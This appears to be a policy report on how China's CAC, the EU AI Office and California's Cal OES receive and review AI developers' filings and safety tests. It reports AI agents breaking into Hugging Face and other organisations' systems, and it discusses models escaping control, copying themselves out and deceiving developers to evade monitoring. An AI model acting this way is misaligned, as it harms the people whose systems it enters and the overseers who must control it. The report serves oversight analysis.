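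The CAC's power depends on a service being open to the public. Companies that sell only to other businesses face much lower hurdles. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch abroad while they waited for approval at home. A model that only the developer's own employees use has no public launch for the CAC to block.

### Who tests the models

Several bodies around the CAC have technical staff. The national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT), which runs the regulator's website, helped draft the 2025 standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a government centre for cybersecurity review and certification. Another institute, which reports to the CAC, has built a language model based on Xi Jinping's political philosophy, according to The Decoder's *China tests "Xi Jinping LLM" as a politically aligned language model*. The agency can therefore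 probably call on people who have trained a model.

It is less certain that any of these people test companies' applications. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced the tests, but Bit Wise could not find out which third parties ran them. Pi and colleagues could not easily observe how officials verify technical documents or whether they have the capacity to do so.

Developers including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek also helped write the standard. Their involvement gives the state engineering knowledge it might struggle to hire, but it also means the companies now take a test they helped design.

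Provincial offices do the first round of review, and a few of them do most of it. Beijing had more than 200 registered models in January 2026, or 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). If the city also accounted for 30% of the 446 services registered in 2025, its office approved two or three a week, not counting any it sent back.

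The standard allows a rough estimate of the labour needed for content tests. An official who repeated the manual tests and spent one minute on each of the 1,600 answers would need about 27 hours. In the four months to October 2026, services completed registration at a rate of about 770 a year. Testing that many services once each would take about 20,500 hours, the work of 14 full-time people. Two rounds at each of two levels of government would take about 55 people. A large state can easily find that many, especially when the job requires more knowledge of official policy than of machine learning.

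### What happens to the documents

The public sees very little of an application, and the technical details stay with the regulator. For the algorithm registry, the CAC periodically posts Word documents that list the algorithm's name and type, the company, the product, its purpose and its number. Anyone who wants to search them has to download the files and compile the data, as Pi and colleagues did.

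There is little evidence on how the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) protects the documents and test accounts that companies submit. This material is worth stealing. The list of blocked keywords shows which words to avoid to get past the filter, and an unfiltered test account lets its user try dangerous questions on a model that may not have launched yet. The Guangzhou guide has no instructions on who may open this material, when officials delete it or what a testing contractor may keep, though the CAC may have internal rules on all three. A company can't protect itself by withholding the material, because it must submit it to launch.

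### Registrations and delays

The CAC had registered 190 generative AI services by August 2024, and the total has grown more than sixfold since. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) covers the first full year in the table below. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) report later notices. The newest figures come from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

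| Period | New services with full review | New apps on the shorter route | Services in total | Apps in total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 | Digital Policy Alert |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 | Yicai |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
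| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

The number of services passing full review nearly tripled from January and February to September and October. The counts do not show whether this happened because the CAC added reviewers, companies got better at preparing applications, or officials spent less time on each one. They also leave out applications that did not pass, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate.

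Accounts of the waiting times date from 2024, when the procedure was new, so waits may now be much shorter or longer. The Hangzhou company took months to complete the procedure, and a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting full review to high-risk models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to streamline registration and reduce companies' costs. The shorter route for apps has since taken over some of the cases, and it handled more than full review did in both July–August and September–October 2026.

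The launch rule makes it very likely that somebody will process a filing, and local governments add to the pressure because they want their companies to succeed. Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. But this pressure is for quick approval, and it gives reviewers no incentive to find subtle problems in the model. The CAC's officials also have reason to hurry. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) relayed a report that some officials hesitate to regulate too much, for fear of holding China back.

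The rule also focuses officials' attention on the period before launch. A company must report changes to its registered information within ten working days, and the standard requires it to repeat its own assessment after an important update. Bit Wise found signs that officials keep talking to companies after launch, much as they do with social media platforms. But by then the company already has its registration number, so officials have less leverage over a model that changes every few weeks.

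### Does reviewing content prepare a state to review frontier risk?

The registration treats political content in far more detail than catastrophic risk:

| Subject | What the 2025 standard requires |
|---|---|
| Politically sensitive output | Eight risks under core socialist values, which include subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism and pornography. Each needs at least 200 keywords and 50 test questions |
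| Weapons | Not among the 31 risks by name. An answer that helped someone make one could count as endangering national security or a person's health |
| Cyberattack | Checks for hidden backdoors and for attacks on the model. No test of whether the model can attack other systems |
| Loss of control | Not among the 31 risks. No test of what a model does when it acts on its own |

The standard does not require a company to include questions about nerve agents in its test bank or an official to ask any, though either could choose to.

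Even with those questions, the tests would not measure a model's dangerous abilities, because a content test counts a refusal as a success. The CAC's unfiltered accounts solve only part of this problem. They remove the outer filter, but the model itself has still learned to refuse, so officials would still have to find ways to get its best performance.

The pass marks are also too lenient for catastrophic risks. A chatbot that gives a politically embarrassing answer one time in ten is a minor problem that censors can deal with afterwards, but one that gives working instructions for a pathogen that often will give them to anyone who keeps asking.

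Judging the answers also requires different people. An official with a few weeks' training can recognise a forbidden statement about Tibet, but only a specialist can tell whether a laboratory protocol would work. Judging also takes far longer. An investigation of one dangerous ability that took 1,500 hours would use as much labour as 56 of the content tests described above.

The case for the registry is that it gives officials experience that most governments lack. They test AI models before launch, order changes and test again, and they have done this for more than a thousand services. Pi and colleagues describe the registry as scaffolding on which the state can gradually build know-how and further requirements. It began with recommendation algorithms and now covers chatbots and models that run on phones. In September and October 2026 it added its first service that imitates a human companion.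 *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that China could build on registration, the emergency guidelines for generative AI and the revised Cybersecurity Law to address severe threats.

The opposite reading, that the registry is censorship paperwork, has some support but goes a little too far. The keyword libraries and the Hangzhou company's months of guesswork fit that description, and everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content control to be the main purpose of the tests. However, most of the 31 risks concern matters such as discrimination, privacy and trade secrets, which regulators elsewhere also care about, and the checks for backdoors have real security value. Officials cannot learn from any of this whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

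The second reading more accurately describes what the CAC can do today, and the first fairly describes what it could become. The rules made in 2025 and 2026 do not close the gap between the two. The revised Cybersecurity Law directs the state to strengthen AI risk monitoring and assessment, as *Boiling the Frog* (2026) explains, but that is a general instruction. The CAC and two other agencies have published joint opinions on AI agents, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that China's rules do not cover agents at all.

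China could close much of the gap by adding a test of dangerous abilities to the registration it already runs. Only the few strongest models would need the test, so the CAC could send those to a small group of biologists and security engineers and leave the rest to its content reviewers. Testing would also have to begin earlier, because by the time a company applies to launch a chatbot, its employees may have been using the model for months, and a thief could have copied it.

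## The EU AI Office

Unlike the Cyberspace Administration of China, the EU AI Office cannot delay a model's launch. Once a model is on sale, the Office can demand documents, test the model itself and, in serious cases, have it taken off the market. Its remit also includes dangers that the Chinese tests largely do not cover, such as a model's ability to attack other systems.

The AI Act gives these powers to the European Commission, which uses them through the Office. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. During that year the Office could ask companies for information but could not penalise those that refused.

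### What arrives without a request

Under the Act, a company that puts a model on the EU market is a provider, and only providers of models with systemic risk must send the Office information without being asked. They must notify it within two weeks of a model reaching the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will, so a notice can arrive while the model is still in training. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers may therefore not have to report a break-in that does little damage.

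The Office gets more information from companies that have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory sends the Office a model report by the time it launches a model with systemic risk. The report covers what the model can do, how the company assessed the risks and why it considers them acceptable. The code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed, so the Office has to ask it for this information.

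The Office gets raw test results, source code and model access only on request, as it does technical documentation. Three channels it opened in August 2026 could help it learn about tests that a company has not mentioned. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a channel for complaints from the public, one for people who work with AI providers, and one for companies that build products on someone else's model. An engineer who has seen a worrying result could tell the Office what to request.

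The Act sets no deadline for reading any of these filings.

### The powers, from mildest to strongest

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office described "technical compliance dialogues" in a published FAQ as its preferred initial tool and said they might intensify after August 2026. These dialogues are probably quicker than a formal procedure, but a company can decline to take part, and the public learns little about what was said.

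If talks don't settle the matter, Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for a false or incomplete answer.

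According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient or if the Office's scientific panel has issued a formal alert about systemic risk. The Office can then demand access to the model through an API (the interface that software uses to send questions to a model) or by other technical means, including access to the source code. It can also appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

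The US Bureau of Industry and Security never claimed this power, which lets officials repeat a developer's test. The kind of access matters a great deal. An ordinary API includes the safeguards that customers encounter, but the phrase "other technical means" seems broad enough to include a version of the model without them.

Under Article 93 the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make any promises the provider offers there legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often agree to change their behaviour without a finding that they broke the law.

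A withdrawal would work well against a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but much less well against one whose weights people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall the copies. It also would not stop the developer from using the model at its offices in California.

Article 101 sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion. Article 101, as adopted in 2024, applies the same ceiling to refusals to provide information or access, although Christoph puts the ceiling for those refusals at only 1% or €7.5 million. If the ceiling for refusals were lower, a provider might choose to be fined for withholding information rather than reveal a serious breach.

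#### Gaps in what the powers cover

Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini. This gap will matter less as developers replace their older models.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, which helps a developer whose unreleased model breaks out. The exemption is much harder to invoke for a model already on sale. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).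 Until a court decides, a provider can argue that it need not answer questions about an unreleased model.

### How many people the Office has

Published counts of the Office's staff differ because they cover different groups, and some include unfilled jobs. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) gave the planned size shortly before the Office opened. Six months later, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, published his own count and called for a much larger staff in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024). The 2025 figures come from data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

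The best source for spring 2026 is Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The member had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, after news about Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking abilities. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) counted the two units that enforce the Act, and a European Commission hiring call (2026) describes the jobs to come.

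| Date | Staff | Who is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 140 | Planned size of the whole Office | Law Society of Ireland |
| December 2024 | About 85 | Whole Office, with about 30 working on the Act | Voss |
| Mid-2025 | More than 100 | Whole Office | data.europa.eu |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Whole Office | Transformer |
| Spring 2026 | More than 140 | Whole Office, with over 40 in the AI safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
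| Summer 2026 | 71 | The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit | Politis |
| During 2027 | About 40 more | Expected job openings, mainly in those two units | European Commission |

The Office therefore took about two years to reach the size planned for its first day.

Another figure in circulation is misleading. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, an Associated Press report from 31 July, wrote that the EU was expanding the Office "with an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring companies. This may refer to the roughly 40 jobs in the hiring call. If so, none of those people can have been at work in August. Applications stayed open until 8 September, according to the European Commission's *Call CNECT RL AI/2026/FG III-IV* (2026), and the jobs are spread over 2027. The Commission's announcement of the start of enforcement mentions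 no new staff.

The other figure, a total of about 165, comes from *The Enforcement Desk* (Nair, 2026), published on a site that describes its writers as AI "minds". It looks like 125 plus 40, which would add unfilled jobs to an old headcount. The Office's own web page, *European AI Office* (European Commission), still said "more than 125" in May 2026, after Virkkunen had given the higher number. If the Commission filled every job and nobody left, the total would rise from 140 to about 180 at the end of 2027.

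#### Lawyers, policy staff and evaluators

About half of the Office has no enforcement role. Four of its six units promote AI research, robotics, innovation, uses of AI for the public good and AI in medicine. The 71 people who would handle filings and investigations work in the other two units.

Since the safety unit has more than 40 of those 71, the regulation and compliance unit has about 30 at most. It mainly needs lawyers, and the European Commission's *Legal Officer in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* (2026) is a vacancy for one in that unit. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That means at least 21 people, though not all of them can necessarily test a frontier model.

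Stein and colleagues estimate that each threat requires up to a dozen auditors. If 12 of the 21 technical people fully examined one threat, nine would be left for everything else.

Not all of the 40 new jobs will go to evaluators. The call invites technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, without giving a number for each. If the Commission splits the jobs evenly, it will hire ten technologists. The mix is defensible up to a point, because the Office investigates in mixed case teams, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring* describes. These teams need engineers who can find faults in models and lawyers who can write decisions that survive appeals by companies with far larger legal budgets.

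Those lawyers also have plenty of other work. The Office supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, as well as chatbots and other products whose maker also built the underlying model. Since 2 December 2026 it has also shared enforcement of a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Complaints about such images may be urgent and easy to understand, so they could well take priority over a 200-page model report.

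### Why hiring is hard

Candidates must be EU citizens, which rules out most of the people who have built or tested a frontier model. Transformer also reported pressure to balance the staff among all 27 member states. András Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, told the publication that this was probably an implicit political wish, not a firm rule. But the legal officer vacancy notice refers to a list of under-represented member states, so nationality has at least some formal role in hiring.

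Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. Transformer found advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, taxed very lightly. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. The Commission's pay scales are rigid, so a manager who finds the right biologist cannot simply offer her more.

Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser about 19 months after applications closed in December 2024. In the current call, someone who applied by 8 September 2026 for a job that opens in late 2027 will have waited more than a year, during which the developers will have released several new generations of models.

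The pool of candidates is small even without these obstacles. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that sought-after European specialists often move to the United States or cities such as London and Paris, and rarely choose Brussels.

Britain has had more success staffing its AI Security Institute. By August 2025 the institute had around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles and pays above normal civil-service rates. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and at least two of the Office's staff left for the institute in 2025. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Office, since the institute enforces no law and can spend all its time on research and testing. But it suggests that the Office's staff shortage comes largely from the Commission's own rules,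 which the EU could change.

### Would 160 people be enough?

The think tank Pour Demain found that the Office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate, and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. Christoph reports this recommendation without the method behind it, so his account does not show how many of the 160 would test models and how many would handle copyright or legal procedure.

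Suppose providers launch eight models with systemic risk in a year, and the Office examines each one for four dangers: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. If each examination takes 12 people one month, or 1,500 hours in total, the Office needs 48,000 hours (8 × 4 × 1,500), which is a year's work for 32 evaluators. Sixteen models would need 64 evaluators. By this rough calculation, a total of 160 staff looks reasonable for the whole operation, including lawyers, managers and the people who run secure computers, but high for evaluators alone.

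The two enforcement units would reach 111 people by the end of 2027 if the Commission filled all 40 jobs and nobody left. They would then need another 49 by 2030. Voss wanted over 200 people in those units by the end of 2025, the size the Commission had promised for the team that enforces its rules on online platforms.

The Commission defends its capacity by citing the technical backgrounds of its safety staff and the help it gets from the EU's cybersecurity agency, both of which Virkkunen mentioned in her answer to Parliament. A smaller office could also plausibly cope, because few companies build models with systemic risk, most of them have signed a code that requires similar reports from each, and the Office can bring in outside experts. Outsiders can run a test, but officials still have to decide which test to run, judge whether the result is serious and defend the decision in court.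 Ten hires with those skills would therefore help the Office more than 40 without them.

### Who else may read the filings

Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule, binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. It protects trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

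The article lets outside experts, not only government employees, read a filing if the Commission gives them a task and they accept the same duty of secrecy. It does not set levels of sensitivity or require a log of who opened each document.

| Who helps | What they can do | What they may see |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel of 60 independent experts | Advise the Office, send it formal alerts about systemic risk and, if appointed, evaluate models | No automatic access to filings. The panel can ask the Commission to request information it needs for its work |
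| Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service | Provide researchers and methods for testing | Filings that the Office shares for a task, without their leaving the Commission |
| ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency | Advise on attacks, software flaws and security | What the Office shares for a task, plus any access a company grants it directly |
| Contracted evaluators | Test a model on the Commission's behalf under Article 92 | The model and the documents needed for that test |

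The panel could be the most useful of these because an alert from it gives the Office grounds to evaluate a model without first exhausting its requests for information. But the panel first met only in summer 2026, and its members have other jobs. They must also be independent of AI providers, a sensible rule that excludes many of the people who know these models best. A member worried about a model may have only public information to support an alert, unless the Commission agrees to ask the provider for more.

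Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández. The offer came before the Office had any power to demand access. The Commission's own talks with Anthropic had been slower. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, from May 2026, reports that four or five meetings had not produced access, while OpenAI had volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. When a journalist asked how the Commission would protect such access from misuse, its spokesman Thomas Regnier promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics.

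Yeni Şafak's *EU Commission confirms AI-generated cyber campaign, no staff-wide breach found* reports that the Commission detected an AI-generated cyberattack on its systems on 22 October. The Commission took several applications offline and found no evidence of a widespread breach of staff data, though Politico quoted an official who thought a large amount of personal data might have been compromised. Nothing suggests that the attackers reached any AI filings, but the attack may make developers less candid when they describe their security.

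Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Finland and Estonia have called for an independent European ability to evaluate the most advanced models. It also reports that Hungary wants a team of outside evaluators who already hold security clearances.

### The first requests for information

The Office used its new powers within a month. OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. The Financial Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July.

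Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, and because 29 August was a Saturday, the same weekend Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn.

The number of companies that received requests is unclear. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission said on 1 September that it had sent requests about safety and copyright to more than 30 companies. Arab48 adds that the recipients included Chinese companies. Mondaq, however, applies that figure to the copyright requests alone, which went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined the Office's informal dialogues. If Mondaq is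 right, the number of companies that had to answer questions about safety is unknown and could be quite small.

According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said the requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. A company's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence about how safe its models are.

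#### What the Office asked

The safety requests covered how companies protect their models from theft and attack, how they use independent evaluators, and how they monitor a model once it is on the market. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler.

As Virkkunen describes them, these questions are mainly about how a company organises its safety work. The answers would show whether a provider had ever hired an outside evaluator, but the Office would probably not learn that a provider had given a good evaluator only two days and a heavily filtered model unless it also asked about test conditions.

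The documents were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a "simple" request but risks a fine if it answers falsely, and Mondaq describes the same rules for the AI products that the Office supervises. For general-purpose models, though, Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request, so ignoring one would have been risky whatever its title, and no company did.

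#### What came back

Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that by 9 November every company had replied and the Office was analysing the answers (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). The requests had gone out 11 weeks earlier, and the Commission had been reviewing replies since at least 11 October.

Headcount alone does not explain the wait. If each of 30 replies took 20 hours to read and 150 hours to follow up, the total would be 5,100 hours, which 71 people could finish in less than three weeks if they did nothing else. But they have other work, and the few specialists who can review the safety answers are the same people who would read incident reports and prepare evaluations. The Office may also be checking carefully because a mistake now could cause it to lose a later court case.

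On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, what kind had taken place in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. Virkkunen said the companies had been filing incident reports but the Commission still had no complete picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that Virkkunen thought the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

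The second request is the best public evidence that someone at the Office reads filings, since officials had the reports, found them inadequate and asked for more. But it came almost four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and the Office could have asked in August how many incidents there had been. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites an October Euronews report that the earlier requests already concerned the summer's break-ins, and that the Office sent them because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen's later account suggests that the August questions were more general and that the Office asked about particular incidents only in November.

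#### What has followed

Virkkunen told the Portuguese journalists that requests for information always come first and that investigations are also possible. As of early December 2026, public reports mention no formal investigation, model evaluation, order or fine against a provider of a general-purpose model under the Act.

Evaluations would need secure test environments. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building its own and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. The Commission would not discuss details or say which model versions it planned to test.

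The Commission's record on online platforms suggests how long the stronger steps may take. It opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against X, within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. By December 2026 it had made preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Critics call this too hesitant. The Commission replies that its decisions must stand up in court and that it wants better services more than fines. It has a point, since Meta had just promised changes to Facebook and Instagram that let the Commission close one case.

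The first of those fines, against X, came in December 2025, 28 months after the rules took effect. At the same pace, the first fine for a provider of a general-purpose model would come at the end of 2028. By then the provider would probably have withdrawn the model in question and released several more capable ones.

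## California's Office of Emergency Services

The EU set up a new office to supervise AI companies, while California sent its AI filings to an existing agency, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES already coordinates the response to major disasters, distributes grants and leads the replacement of the state's 911 telephone system, which handles more than 25 million emergency calls a year. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), a budget paper from March, lists 1,914 positions and $3 billion in the agency's proposed budget for the 2026-27 fiscal year, including $2.4 billion for grants and disaster funding.

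Cal OES also oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates cybersecurity across the state government. The Center's website links to Cal OES's portal for AI filings.

Cal OES is a more sensible choice than it first appears. People who work in disaster response are used to urgent reports, and its cybersecurity centre should know how to protect secret documents. The agency also already had a duty involving AI. Public.Law's *Government Code section 11549.65* requires it to analyse, as appropriate, the threats that generative AI poses to California's critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties, and to send the results to the Governor. Developers' filings would help with that analysis. But none of the agency's nine divisions is devoted to AI, and judging a developer's safety tests is very different from coordinating firefighters.

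### How the filings ended up at Cal OES

Earlier versions of SB 53 required developers to send incident reports to the Attorney General, who heads the California Department of Justice. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), which covers the final version, names Cal OES as the recipient in its digest. But it also includes a statement from the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, and a letter from the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and both still describe developers reporting to the Attorney General.

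The transfer of incident reports to Cal OES seems to have happened within a few days. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill's 2 September version, does not mention Cal OES in its opening summary. A second analysis by the Legislature, also titled *SB 53* (2025), covers the 5 September version, in which Cal OES receives both kinds of filing. This analysis lists 13 recent amendments, but the transfer is not among them. The Assembly voted on the bill a week later, and Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September.

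Other amendments on that list changed what Cal OES would receive:

- Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. They would send Cal OES confidential summaries instead.
- Large developers would not need independent audits, which an earlier version had required from 2030.
- Some kinds of critical safety incident would count only if they caused actual harm.
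- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

Cal OES staff may now be the only people outside a company who read about the risks of using its models internally, but the Legislature removed the audits that could have helped them judge whether what they read is accurate.

Developers might be franker with Cal OES, an emergency agency, than with a prosecutor like the Attorney General, but the difference is probably small. NASA collects pilots' safety reports because pilots would not trust the agency that punishes them, but pilots also get some protection from penalties when they report. SB 53 gives developers no such protection, and Cal OES can pass their incident reports to other state agencies.

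### Two people to read and eight to enforce

After the change of recipient, the cost estimates no longer matched the bill. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year and eight staff, including attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, as well as outside consultants. Their work would include setting up the reporting channels and reviewing incident reports, but the amended bill had just given those tasks to Cal OES. The Senate's analysis has no figure for Cal OES.

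The Senate budget paper from March 2026 repeats the state administration's explanation that late amendments had kept Cal OES's costs out of the estimates. This is only partly right, because the California Legislature's analysis of the 5 September version included a rough estimate. It put the ongoing costs at possibly "the low millions of dollars annually", depending on staffing, and warned of significant one-time spending on IT.

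Cal OES got much less than that. According to the California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026), the final agreement, which the Governor and legislative leaders announced on 26 June, kept the amounts the Governor had proposed for Cal OES and the Department of Justice.

| Department | Main work under SB 53 | Estimate in the September 2025 analyses | Final 2026-27 budget agreement |
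|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Receives filings, reviews incident reports, writes an annual report | Possibly low millions of dollars a year (Assembly); none (Senate) | Two positions and $618,000 a year |
| Department of Justice | Sues developers, reviews reports from their employees | At least low hundreds of thousands of dollars if it hires enforcement staff (Assembly); eight staff and about $2 million a year, including review of incident reports (Senate) | Eight positions and $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year |
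| Department of Technology | Recommends changes to the law's definitions | Possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars a year (Assembly) | One IT manager, plus $360,000 once for temporary staff or consultants |

The Department of Justice has as many positions as it wanted when it expected to read the incident reports itself. It may well need them, because suing a large AI company is slow and expensive, and the department must also publish an annual report on what employees have disclosed. Even so, California funds four times as many people to enforce the law as to read the filings.

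The two Cal OES positions were on a list of non-discussion items at the Senate subcommittee's March hearing. The same list included three positions to help cities and counties plan the evacuation of pets. The comparison suggests how modest the request was, although pet planning involves hundreds of local governments and SB 53 only a handful of companies.

Neither budget document gives titles for the two positions. Both describe the money as paying for the two filing channels, and neither mentions anyone to evaluate the filings. At $309,000 per position, some of the money probably goes to the portal itself or to contractors. If Cal OES hires a portal administrator and a policy analyst, it will have nobody who can tell a good safety test from a poor one. It would do much better to fill one of the positions with an engineer who has tested AI agents.

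Funding for the positions also came late, since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and the fiscal year that covers them began on 1 July. A large developer on the default schedule could have filed two summaries by then. Cal OES presumably used existing staff to open the portal and receive them.

The cybersecurity centre has a second AI deadline at about the same time. By law, it has until 1 January 2027 to write a guide to sharing information between AI and cybersecurity specialists (Counsel Stack). The Governor's proposed budget for 2026-27 included two more positions for this work. The new staff could perhaps help with the filings once the guide is finished, although the proposed funding for their positions falls from $717,000 to $463,000 in the second year.

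### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature defined its four kinds of critical safety incident so narrowly that many events most people would call serious don't qualify.

| The event, in the words of SB 53 | What else must be true | An event that would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" | Someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result | A foreign government steals the weights and has not yet used them |
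| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The harm comes from expert-level weapons help, from a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or from a model evading control | A criminal closely directs a model as it shuts down a hospital's computers |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model" | It causes death or bodily injury | A model copies itself to an outside server, and the developer finds and deletes the copy before anyone is hurt |
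| A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring | This happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | A model hides its actions in a test of whether it would hide them |

The third example would become reportable under the fourth row if the model had deceived its developer in order to escape.

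Several parts of the definition are open to argument. SB 53 does not define "loss of control". Catastrophic risk, in the second row, starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, so a developer could argue that an accident that killed 20 people did not qualify. The developer would still have to report those deaths if it had lost control of the model, but it might not have to if a user had been directing the model.

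The developer makes these judgements first. It has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, so a company that spends two months deciding whether its model's deception increased catastrophic risk could claim that the 15 days began only when it decided. The state Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, quoted in the California Legislature's analysis, instead called the deadline inflexible because a company may not know all the facts after 15 days. SB 53 solves most of that problem by letting developers amend their reports.

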